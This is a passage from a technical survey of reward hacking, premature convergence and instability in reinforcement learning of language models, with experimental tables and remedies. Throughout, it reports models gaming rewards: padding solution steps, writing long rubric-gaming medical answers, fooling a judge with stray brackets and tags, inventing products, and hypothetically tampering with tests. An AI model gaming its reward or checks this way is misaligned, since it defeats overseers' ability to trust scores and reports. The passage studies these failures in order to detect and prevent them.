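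In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead limited how much a very high score could add to the reward. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A difference of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Going from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007, so pushing the score to extremes gains little.

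Fu's team trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO and compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The trained model won 0.1 per cent of comparisons with the raw reward and 70.8 per cent with the sigmoid. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0 per cent, so limiting the reward was not enough by itself. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO. The team think this is because much of its benefit comes from steadying the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict future reward and that GRPO does not have.

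Both remedies remove variance in the reward, which can slow learning, as Razin and colleagues found in 2025. They are worthwhile when most of the variance they remove is noise or comes from reward that no longer tracks quality. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that rounding may lower a model's peak ability by slowing its learning.

### Points for steps that lead nowhere

Step-level scores are most attractive in long tasks, where one final score has to cover dozens of decisions. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Their baseline rewarded only the finished work. They then had a language model score every turn and added those scores to the advantage:

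advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ · turn advantage

where the turn advantage compares a turn with the same-numbered turns of other rollouts. They either kept λ at 0.5 throughout or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. "Fine Cut" was the longest type of task.

| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Rollouts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
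| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| With turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| With turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the model made about three times as many tool calls as the baseline. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Late in training, the turn scores rose while the outcome scores fell. This can happen because a high turn score can outweigh a negative outcome advantage. For example, if a failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.58 and one of its turns scores 1.5 standard deviations above average, the turn's total is −0.58 + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.17, so training reinforces the turn even though the rollout failed.

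The same scores were useful early in training, especially for Fine Cut. The untrained model's attempts at that task mixed good and bad turns much more than its attempts at the shorter tasks did, so one score for the whole rollout was a poorer guide to each turn. Reducing their weight kept most of the early benefit and meant that later updates depended only on the outcome.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that models solving mathematics problems exploited step scores in opposite ways, depending on the reward formula. One formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60 per cent to the final verdict. A wrong solution with three of its four steps correct earns 0.30 under this formula, but splitting the easy parts until 19 of 20 steps are correct raises the reward to 0.38. Models broke simple operations into many steps. Another formula divided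 each step's reward by the number of steps, and models put the whole solution into a single step.

Step scores still produced the best result in that study. Rahman's team used them only as a filter, to avoid penalising correct steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. Average accuracy on three tests was 44.0 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for the final verdict alone. But the filter needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the models padded their solutions until the judge missed most errors.

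Extra rewards can also make training collapse. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes sudden collapses early in training, from which the policy never recovered, after rewards were added for longer reasoning and for reconstructing a chart's data table. One remedy was to introduce the length reward gradually.

### Rubrics and the price of easy criteria

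A rubric adds detail by listing criteria for the answer instead of steps. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria, so an answer can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of a detailed reward on medical advice. Training a four-billion-parameter model on summed criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer got the key decision right for the patient. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

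Editing the untrained model's answers showed that the incentive existed before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the reward combined them. When a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the physicians' score was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void them raised it to 36.8. Halving the length limit barely helped. Merging all the criteria into one group removed the easy points and protected the physicians' score equally well. But about two-thirds of the sampled groups of rollouts then had identical rewards, which removed much of the learning signal, and the rubric score was lower.

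Even the best of these versions recovered less than 40 per cent of the loss, so summing cannot be the whole explanation. Summing is also not always harmful, since the same kind of reward improved answers to writing tasks.

Errors by the judge account for another part. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check each newly credited criterion. When a weak judge supplied the reward in training on medical tasks, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With a strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A common error was to give full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice.

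Problems remained even with a strong judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained one when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, faults the rubric mostly did not specify. *Rubric Dropout* scores a random selection of a fixed rubric's criteria each time to make the rubric harder to exploit.

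### Reward components that cancel out

If adding up criteria hides information, one alternative is to normalise each component separately before combining them. Verma tried this with a search agent whose reward had five components: answer accuracy, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. None of four runs (G1 to G4) beat an earlier run that used a single combined reward.

| Run | Variation | Outcome |
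|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five channels, normalised separately | Failed; no best score recorded |
| G2 | Channels for search strategy | Unstable and crashed; no best score recorded |
| G3 | Strategy channels that count only under a condition | Ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning |
| G4 | Channels weighted by marginal benefit within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma attributes the partial cancellation of the gradients to correlation between the channels, but the problem comes from channels that pull in opposite directions, since channels that improve together would reinforce each other. For example, a thorough search might have an accuracy of 0.8 and a cost of 0.05, and a hasty one an accuracy of 0.6 and a cost of 0.01. Subtracting cost from accuracy gives 0.75 and 0.59, which clearly favours the thorough search. If the channels are normalised separately, the thorough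 search scores +1 for accuracy and −1 for cost, and the hasty one scores the reverse. With equal weights both totals are zero, because a trivial difference in cost now counts as much as a large difference in accuracy.

These runs come from one practitioner and cannot establish the cause. Two have no recorded best score, one ended in a memory failure, and the run they failed to beat also used a method for controlling entropy. That run's combined reward already made credit for good behaviour depend on a correct answer, which Verma thinks left little for separate channels to add. Verma also notes that using separate channels may work where they are independent of one another.

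### Adding detail without changing the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. This is called potential-based shaping.

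With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. They add up to the last potential minus the first, because the potentials in between cancel. If the final state always has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

In the date-reading task, the potential could be the share of tests the current program passes. Going from three passing tests to eight adds 0.5 to the reward, and breaking those five tests again subtracts 0.5, so the model gains nothing by repeatedly breaking and repairing its code. If it stops at eight, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts 0.8 and cancels everything the model collected. With ordinary partial credit, it would keep the 0.8.

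Rewards without this structure can teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward based on single moves is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when it is not known how the environment works.

The guarantee does not fix a faulty reward. If copying an answer key was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards. (Leaving out detail is not automatically safe either, as Skalse and colleagues showed with their cleaning robot example.) The guarantee also does not cover how fast training reaches the best policy, and a misleading potential can slow it down.

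Potential-based shaping does little for GRPO in its basic form, which gives each rollout one total score. All rollouts for a task start from the same state, so with γ = 1 shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every score and leaves the advantages unchanged. A group of eight failed rollouts therefore still produces no gradient. Shaping helps learners that respond to each step's reward as it arrives, such as those with a critic that has not yet learned which states are promising.

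A rollout that hits the token limit keeps the points for its unfinished work unless the designers reset its final potential to zero. The turn scores in the video-editing experiment had no such cancellation. Another well-rated turn could always add to the reward, and the model kept that reward even if it failed to deliver a result.

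## Can the same steepness cause both failures?

The same steepness can cause both failures when a training method turns reward gaps directly into large updates. If reward gaps are large compared with the KL penalty, the objective favours a policy that almost always gives the top-scoring answer, even if that answer is a hack. But training becomes unstable when its updates are too large for the local curvature, and a strong preference for one answer doesn't by itself make them too large.

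### Where the sharpening factor comes from

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability for it. With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To find the best policy, define a target

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

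J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The policy does not affect the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between the policy and the target, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the target is the best policy. Dividing the target's probability for one answer by its probability for another cancels Z and leaves the reference odds multiplied by exp(κ), where the sharpening factor κ is the reward gap between the two answers divided by β.

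At β = 0.001, even small gaps have a large effect.

| Reward gap | κ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

If a hack scores 0.1 higher than a sound answer, the target practically always picks the hack, even if the reference policy gives the sound answer a million times as often. A scoring error of that size therefore has as much effect as a real difference in quality.

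Since κ describes only the target, Jia and colleagues also define an effective κ for a single update as the change in the log odds between a high-advantage and a low-advantage rollout. An update that moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:2 has an effective κ of ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

### Steep targets and flat objectives

A large κ does not imply a large sharpness λ. For example, a policy might choose between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, with a reference policy that picks each half the time. If p is the probability of the better answer and z is the difference between the two logits, the objective's slope is p(1 − p)(1 − βz). The slope is zero at z = 1/β, where the curvature is βp(1 − p).

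| β | κ | Better answer's probability at the target | Curvature at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000005 |

The curvature is lower at the target with the larger κ, because a policy that is almost certain barely changes when its logits change slightly. On the way to the target, the curvature peaks at about 0.1 when β is small. Cutting β further raises κ but hardly affects that peak, so it doesn't force plain gradient descent to use a smaller step size. Larger rewards would. In a neural network, the curvature also depends on how the parameters affect the logits.

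### Three runs with different κ

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. They used a reward gap of 5 with β = 0.001 (κ = 5000), a gap of 2 with the same β (κ = 2000), and a gap of 1 with β = 0.005 (κ = 200).

The larger κ was, the sooner accuracy levelled off. But the runs with smaller κ also ended at lower accuracy. The experiment therefore links κ to the speed of convergence without showing that a large κ makes convergence premature, since none of the gentler runs found a better solution in the time available. (To date each plateau, Jia and colleagues fitted a smooth curve and looked for the point where it had almost stopped changing and had little of its rise left.)

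The runs also can't isolate the effect of κ, because reward scale and β changed together and each setting had only one run. AdamW's rescaling of each step also largely cancels a change in reward scale, so the runs at 5000 and 2000 should have differed mainly in the relative weight of an already tiny penalty.

A separate GRPO comparison suggests that this weight matters little when β is so small. Removing the KL penalty makes κ infinite, but it raised the average benchmark score only from 59.87 to 60.27 per cent. Step size and the clipping of probability ratios still limited each update, so the effective κ stayed finite.

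### Raising entropy for 500 steps

If a loss of entropy causes the plateau, preventing that loss early should improve the result. Jia and colleagues tested this with three runs of Qwen3-8B. The first used ordinary GRPO throughout. The second added 0.01 times the entropy to the objective for the first 500 steps, and the third added the same bonus to the reward over the same period. These two runs then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps.

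Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither led to a higher final plateau. Once they ended, entropy and accuracy moved back towards their values in the ordinary run, with accuracy lagging behind at first. A temporary increase in entropy was therefore not enough here, but a bonus that lasts for the whole run, or one that favours useful variety, might still help.

In the three runs with different κ, entropy predicted accuracy ten steps later, but it improved the prediction much less when κ was also a predictor. Jia and colleagues do not treat this as proof of causation, because the analysis does not account for how far training had progressed.

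### Reward budgeting

Their own remedy, reward budgeting, divides a total reward of 1 among each problem's rollouts. It subtracts the lowest reward for that problem from each rollout's reward, divides the results by their sum, and then subtracts the average share. If k of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets 1/k before the average is subtracted. Reward budgeting skips problems whose rollouts all get the same reward.

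| Correct rollouts | Budgeted advantages (correct / wrong) | GRPO advantages (correct / wrong) | κ with budgeting | κ with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 1000 | 3024 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.38 / −0.13 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 500 | 2309 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.13 / −0.13 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 250 | 2000 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.02 / −0.13 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 143 | 3024 |

Here κ is the gap between the two advantages divided by β = 0.001. GRPO updates the model as strongly when seven rollouts succeed as when one does, while budgeting makes weaker updates as the model gets better at a problem. For pass-or-fail rewards, Jia and colleagues proved that the average update, before clipping, follows an objective with diminishing returns. A small improvement counts in proportion to (1 − (1 − p)⁷)/p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem. This expression equals 6.8 at a success rate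 of 1 per cent and 1.1 at 90 per cent, so training puts more weight on hard problems.

Budgeting raised the five-test average by 3.2 to 6.7 points across six methods on Qwen3-8B, and by 2.9 to 5.8 points on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Entropy usually fell further with budgeting than without it, so the gains did not depend on preserving entropy. The effective κ also fluctuated less from update to update.

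The largest single gains look more impressive than they are. A gain of 10 points on AIME24 or AIME25, two competition tests of 30 problems each, means three more problems solved. Even if the new model solved three extra problems and lost none, three fair coin tosses would all come up heads one time in eight. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the three small tests account for 30 of the 33 points gained across the five tests, while the score on the 500 problems of MATH500 rose by 1.2 points. The Qwen scores are described as averages over eight answers per problem, which would allow AIME scores to vary in steps of 0.42 points, yet every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems.

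The scores change in the same direction across methods, which is better evidence than any one of these scores, although the methods share tests and training data. Jia and colleagues say their measurements do not isolate what caused the gains.

### The same κ with different results

Reference resets can change the path to the target while holding κ constant. Training runs for a while with a KL penalty, then the current policy becomes the new reference and training continues. Each round multiplies the odds by exp(gap/β), so k completed rounds have the same target as one run with a penalty of β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target as one run at β = 0.06.

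Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared these two settings in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), using summaries of Reddit posts and a stronger "gold" reward model as the judge. After about 1,200 updates, the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. In their main comparison, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summary 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty, a difference that the target alone cannot explain.

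They attribute it to flatness. In each round, the gradient first grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward became less sensitive to random changes in the parameters, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers.

### From flatness to an accurate reward

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. Under some assumptions, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, the proxy must be wrong about at least one answer in any such pair.

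Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by 3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human comparisons, turns a reward difference into a preference probability with a sigmoid. People should then prefer the better answer at most 62 per cent of the time, while the proxy predicts 95 per cent for its favourite. If a fraction P of the policy's answer pairs have gaps at least this wide, the proxy's excess prediction loss is at least

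2(0.953 − 0.622)² · P ≈ 0.22P

With P = 10 per cent, that is 0.022. (Guessing 50 per cent every time gives a total loss of 0.69.)

The proof assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped noise and a smooth proxy, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The assumption that the true reward changes gradually is also questionable in mathematics, where "12" and "13" look similar but only one may be correct.

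### Penalising the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the gradient, so that training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the penalty's strength. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. They instead compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny distance along it, and compute the gradient again on the same rollouts. The difference shows how quickly the gradient changes in that direction. In one setup this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the rollouts takes 7.4 seconds.

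They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Either a program checked the answers, or a small language model judged them with access to the correct solution. The table gives the true accuracy for two model sizes.

| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
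| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and made-up tags, and the gradient grew as this hacking began. The gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without a penalty improved accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250 but reduced it on the hardest from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent.

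The gradient penalty may also steady training. In the GSM8K and MATH experiments, it worked better with a step size of 5 millionths than with 3 millionths, the value used for the other runs. But it did not always outperform other methods. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated an instruction-following experiment with three different reward models, reference resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate one.

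### Sharp rewards for images

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured steepness in the output itself, as the drop in reward when a generated image changes slightly in the worst possible direction. While they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model, this drop correlated at −0.80 with the score from a second reward model and −0.67 with the score from a third, both of which stood in for human preference. The drop and the scores all change as training proceeds, so the correlations do not prove that steep rewards caused the scores to decline.

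Their remedy slightly changes the image and the generator's parameters in the directions that lower the reward most, then follows the reward gradient from there. They added it to AlignProp, an existing training method, and tested the combination on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | Score on the training reward | Score on the second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
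| AlignProp with the remedy | 32.02 | 21.53 |

Plain AlignProp slightly raised the reward it optimised but lowered the other score, a mild case of reward hacking. The remedy improved both. A steep reward may therefore have made good solutions harder to find as well as making hacks more attractive. However, most of this evidence comes from reward models, and the human study had only 17 raters.

### Can a hack be flat?

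The blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* proposed an earlier method based on the idea that if a small change in a few word probabilities brings a huge gain in reward, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward. The method discourages the model's most probable next token when its advantage is suspiciously high.

The post's experiment rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for positive sentiment, and gave a much larger reward for any text containing "Nietzsche". The word appeared in 85 per cent of outputs after ordinary training and 26 per cent under the new method. The two groups of 50 models scored about equally on sentiment alone.

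One objection raised in discussion of the post is that a more capable agent may find hacks that survive small mistakes. A clumsy coding agent that tampers with its tests may break the whole program with one slip. A skilled agent notices the slip and repairs it, so many slightly different versions of its policy still earn the full reward, which makes the hack a broad, flat optimum.

Flatness can't show whether a policy has settled on a hack or on honest work, as an example with two answers illustrates. Suppose a hack scores 0.2 more than honest work and the policy chooses it with probability p. The slope of the expected score with respect to the difference in logits is 0.2p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.002 at p = 0.99. If honest work scored 0.2 more instead, the slopes would be the same with the two answers swapped. Worse, once the hack's probability exceeds one half, making it more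 likely shrinks the gradient, so a gradient penalty pushes the policy further towards the hack.

The post's own measurements give the objection some support. In ten conventionally trained models, the curvature close to the final parameters was similar for hacking and non-hacking models. Differences appeared only when the parameter changes were larger or affected just the last layer. The hacking models were at taller peaks, but their reward rose by 1 with every repetition of the bonus word, without limit, which would make their peaks taller anyway.

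Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient penalty could cause reward hacking if the reward has flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this. Their judge was vulnerable to odd formatting, a brittle exploit that a gradient penalty is well suited to catching. The penalty is less suited to a reward model that overrates all long answers, because small changes in wording don't remove the extra reward.

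### Two anchors that pull apart

The usual protection against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward is more likely to be accurate. The usual protection against instability is to clip the probability ratios, which keeps the policy close to the one that produced the latest rollouts.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that these restrictions increasingly conflict as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Suppose the KL penalty in effect keeps the policy within a distance of 3 from its starting point, and clipping keeps it within 1 of its last version. The first update can move the policy by 1. Once the policy is 2.8 from its starting point, the next update can move it only 0.2 further out, even if a full step would be stable and lead to better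 answers.

Whether a looser anchor is safer or more dangerous depends on the reward. In the GSM8K results, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy when a program checked the answers but raised it when the judge, which the model could fool, checked them.

He and colleagues put both anchors into one objective, with a weight α on the starting policy π₀ and 1 − α on the current policy πₜ. The best next policy is then proportional to

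π₀(y)^α · πₜ(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β)

where A is the advantage. If the odds of an answer were 1 to 99 at the start and are now 1 to 4, α = 0.1 gives reference odds of about 1 to 5.5. The anchor has followed the policy most of the way.

This separates two kinds of sharpening that a single fixed reference combines. With an advantage gap of 1 and β = 0.05, each round adds 20 to the log odds before the anchor pulls them back. If the gap stays the same and every round reaches its target, the log odds settle at 1/(αβ) above their starting value, which is 200 for α = 0.1. So β limits the push in each round and αβ limits the total drift, which has no limit when α = 0.

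Their algorithm, DAR, trains the model to imitate its own sampled answers, giving more weight to better ones. The exponential in the target is a direct source of instability here. At β = 0.05, an answer with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and could dominate the whole update. He and colleagues therefore cap the weights, and a cap of 20 worked best. At that β, the cap applies to advantages above about 0.15 if the starting and current policies give the answer equal probability. The cap steadies training by removing most differences in weight among the better answers.

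Across three tasks, DAR's answers beat those of the starting model an average of 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for GRPO. Most of DAR's advantage came from summarisation, and the two methods were almost level on harmlessness. With α = 0, the answers became needlessly long and 8 per cent lacked the end-of-response marker, which He and colleagues classify as reward hacking. A variant that kept both anchors but used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of weighted imitation was unstable, and its reward collapsed.

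## How can one tell which failure is happening?

The most useful check is to compare the training reward with a score from a grader not used in training. If the reward rises while the independent score falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward. If both level off or both drop, other measurements help distinguish premature convergence from instability. Most of these signals have several possible causes, so a firm diagnosis usually requires changing one part of the training and observing the effect.

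### What each signal does

| Signal | Healthy convergence | Premature convergence | Reward hacking | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises, then levels off | Levels off too low | Rises or stays high | Swings or drops suddenly |
| Held-out score, independent grader | Rises with the reward | Levels off too low | Stalls or falls | Swings or drops with the reward |
| Entropy | Falls gradually | Often falls fast and stays low | No fixed pattern | Often surges, sometimes crashes |
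| Reward spread within a group | Shrinks as most rollouts succeed | Near zero although the task is unsolved | Shrinks once every rollout uses the hack | Erratic |
| KL from the reference | Grows, then slows | Stops growing early | Often keeps growing | Jumps |
| Gradient norm | Steady or shrinking | Near zero | May grow as the hack begins | Spikes or keeps climbing |
| Sharpness | Near or below the limit set by the step size | No clear sign | No clear sign | Above the limit without falling back |

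Reward is often slow to show a failure. Verma trained a search agent whose reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. In Verma's runs, reward also lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are little evidence that learning has stopped.

A held-out score comes from tasks the model did not train on. Detecting reward hacking also requires a different grader, because answers that exploit a flaw in the training grader will still work on new tasks if the grader is the same.

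Entropy falls in healthy runs as well as failing ones, so Verma treats low entropy as a warning and stops a run only if the reward spread has also vanished and the held-out score has stopped improving. Rising entropy can be just as bad a sign. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, describes training runs in which entropy exploded along with surges in the gradient norm and a growing mismatch between the program that samples rollouts and the one that computes gradients.

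The reward spread within a group of rollouts for the same problem is near zero both when they all succeed and when they all fail. The share of groups without any spread helps to interpret a flat reward curve. If most groups still contain different scores, the model may be learning more than the curve shows. If almost none do, it has little left to learn from, although the remaining groups may be enough. One of Verma's mathematics runs had a loss of zero on 70 per cent of its steps and still improved.

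The spread can also vanish because the policy has converged on a worthless answer that always scores well. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examined training without correct labels, where the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In the runs that collapsed, the reward went to 1 while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input. In another run the reward also rose, but held-out accuracy stayed far above chance, so the reward curve alone could not distinguish this run from the collapsed ones.

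KL divergence from the reference model grows whenever a model learns something, so its level means little by itself. It is suspicious when KL keeps climbing while the reward rises and the held-out score falls. Verma suggests investigating when KL reaches about 0.5, as a starting point that each team should adjust to its own runs.

The gradient norm combines signal and noise, so it can rise even as the signal shrinks. If the useful part of the gradient has length 1 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 0.5, the total length is about 1.1. If the useful part shrinks to 0.2 and the noise grows to 2, the total rises to about 2.0. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the norm rise while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. They expected the useful part to shrink as the model fitted its data, so they took the rise as a sign that noise was coming to dominate. Accuracy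 collapsed at around step 300.

The sharpness row is the hardest to use, because sharpness near the stability limit is normal in ordinary gradient descent and few reinforcement learning teams measure it. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that their failing runs had moved into a region of high curvature that amplified small numerical errors.

### Six types of transition

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, classifies transitions by comparing the proxy's scores with the judge's. A transition is the change in scores from one saved checkpoint to the next, either for a single prompt or for the average over all prompts.

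The experiments used language models about the size of GPT-2, small by current standards, and conversation prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Abahana compared several versions of PPO with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A learned reward model supplied the proxy score. Two outside language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The data covered 61 checkpoints. Matching answers to the same 64 prompts across checkpoints gave 1,920 single-prompt transitions.

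| Type | Proxy score | Main judge's score | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises | 100 |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | 127 |
| Optimisation collapse | Falls | Falls | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged | 748 |
| Evaluator gaming | Any | Moves opposite to the second judge's | 75 |

Evaluator gaming is a separate flag that can accompany any type in which the main judge's score changes. Another 724 transitions fit none of the first five types because only one of the two scores changed, which is common when a judge rates in whole numbers.

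One clear case of reward hacking involved a question about tax software. The earlier answer recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one invented products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Reward hacking was most common under PPO without a KL penalty, occurring in 37 of 256 transitions (14.5 per cent). Subtracting a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward reduced this to about 11 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. DPO and the reference models, which had only supervised training, showed no hacking in 512 transitions, but neither score changed in 418 of those.

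Averaging over prompts hid some of the hacking. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed the hacking pattern but the averages never did. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the run without a KL penalty, for instance, the average proxy score fell and the judge's average score rose, which is the opposite of hacking, yet 12 of the 64 prompts showed hacking. Averaging could also exaggerate disagreement between the two judges. Their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions, but their ratings of individual answers did so in only 4 per cent of cases.

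Abahana also reports that the most common single-prompt type differed from the type assigned to the average in all 30 transitions where both were available. The two methods would usually assign different types anyway, because averages almost always move at least slightly, while ratings of single answers often stay the same.

Noise may also explain part of the hacking count. Of the 120 transitions in which both scores moved in the run without a KL penalty, 37 were hacking, 26 stable alignment, 27 collapse and 30 under-alignment. The four counts would be roughly this similar if the proxy and judge scores moved independently. Each judge rated each answer only once, so a drop of one point may just be an inconsistent rating. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, the number of single-prompt hacking transitions fell from 127 to 86, and the four found in the averages disappeared.

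The classification is still useful for deciding which answers to read. It is less useful for measuring how often models hack, and it can't detect premature convergence directly, because a finished run and a stuck one both stop changing.

### Warnings before the reward falls

In Verma's failed runs with separately normalised reward components, the search agent's number of turns per episode (searches and page reads) spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening once the count passes 1.5 times its usual level.

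The number of turns could plausibly spike before reward falls, because an agent can search erratically for a while and still find enough answers to keep its reward up. But the evidence is thin. It comes from four runs of one agent, all of which failed, and Verma shows no curves for them. Without healthy runs for comparison, we can't tell how often the count spikes harmlessly, as it might when an agent learns to research a question more thoroughly. Verma calls the 1.5 threshold a rule of thumb. A failing agent may also search less, as the biomedical system described earlier did. A sudden change in the number of turns is therefore a good reason to read some transcripts before deciding whether to stop a run.

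Zhang and colleagues found a similar signal in the length of answers. In both models they trained, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. In the smaller model, this happened about 200 steps before the collapse. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the gradient error caused by mismatched programs is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the upper bound on the error ninefold. Longer answers may also reflect better reasoning, so this warning has the same weakness as the turn count.

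*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more rigorous test. Its agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment, and earned a small extra reward linked to how well they predicted what they would observe next. In the runs that failed, the agents settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. By the end of these runs, they predicted perfectly but used all 50 permitted steps in each episode and completed no tasks.

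Wang's rule gave a warning when entropy had declined, prediction accuracy had reached 95 per cent, and episodes lasted at least 95 per cent of the permitted length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to other runs. It flagged all three further collapses of this kind, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

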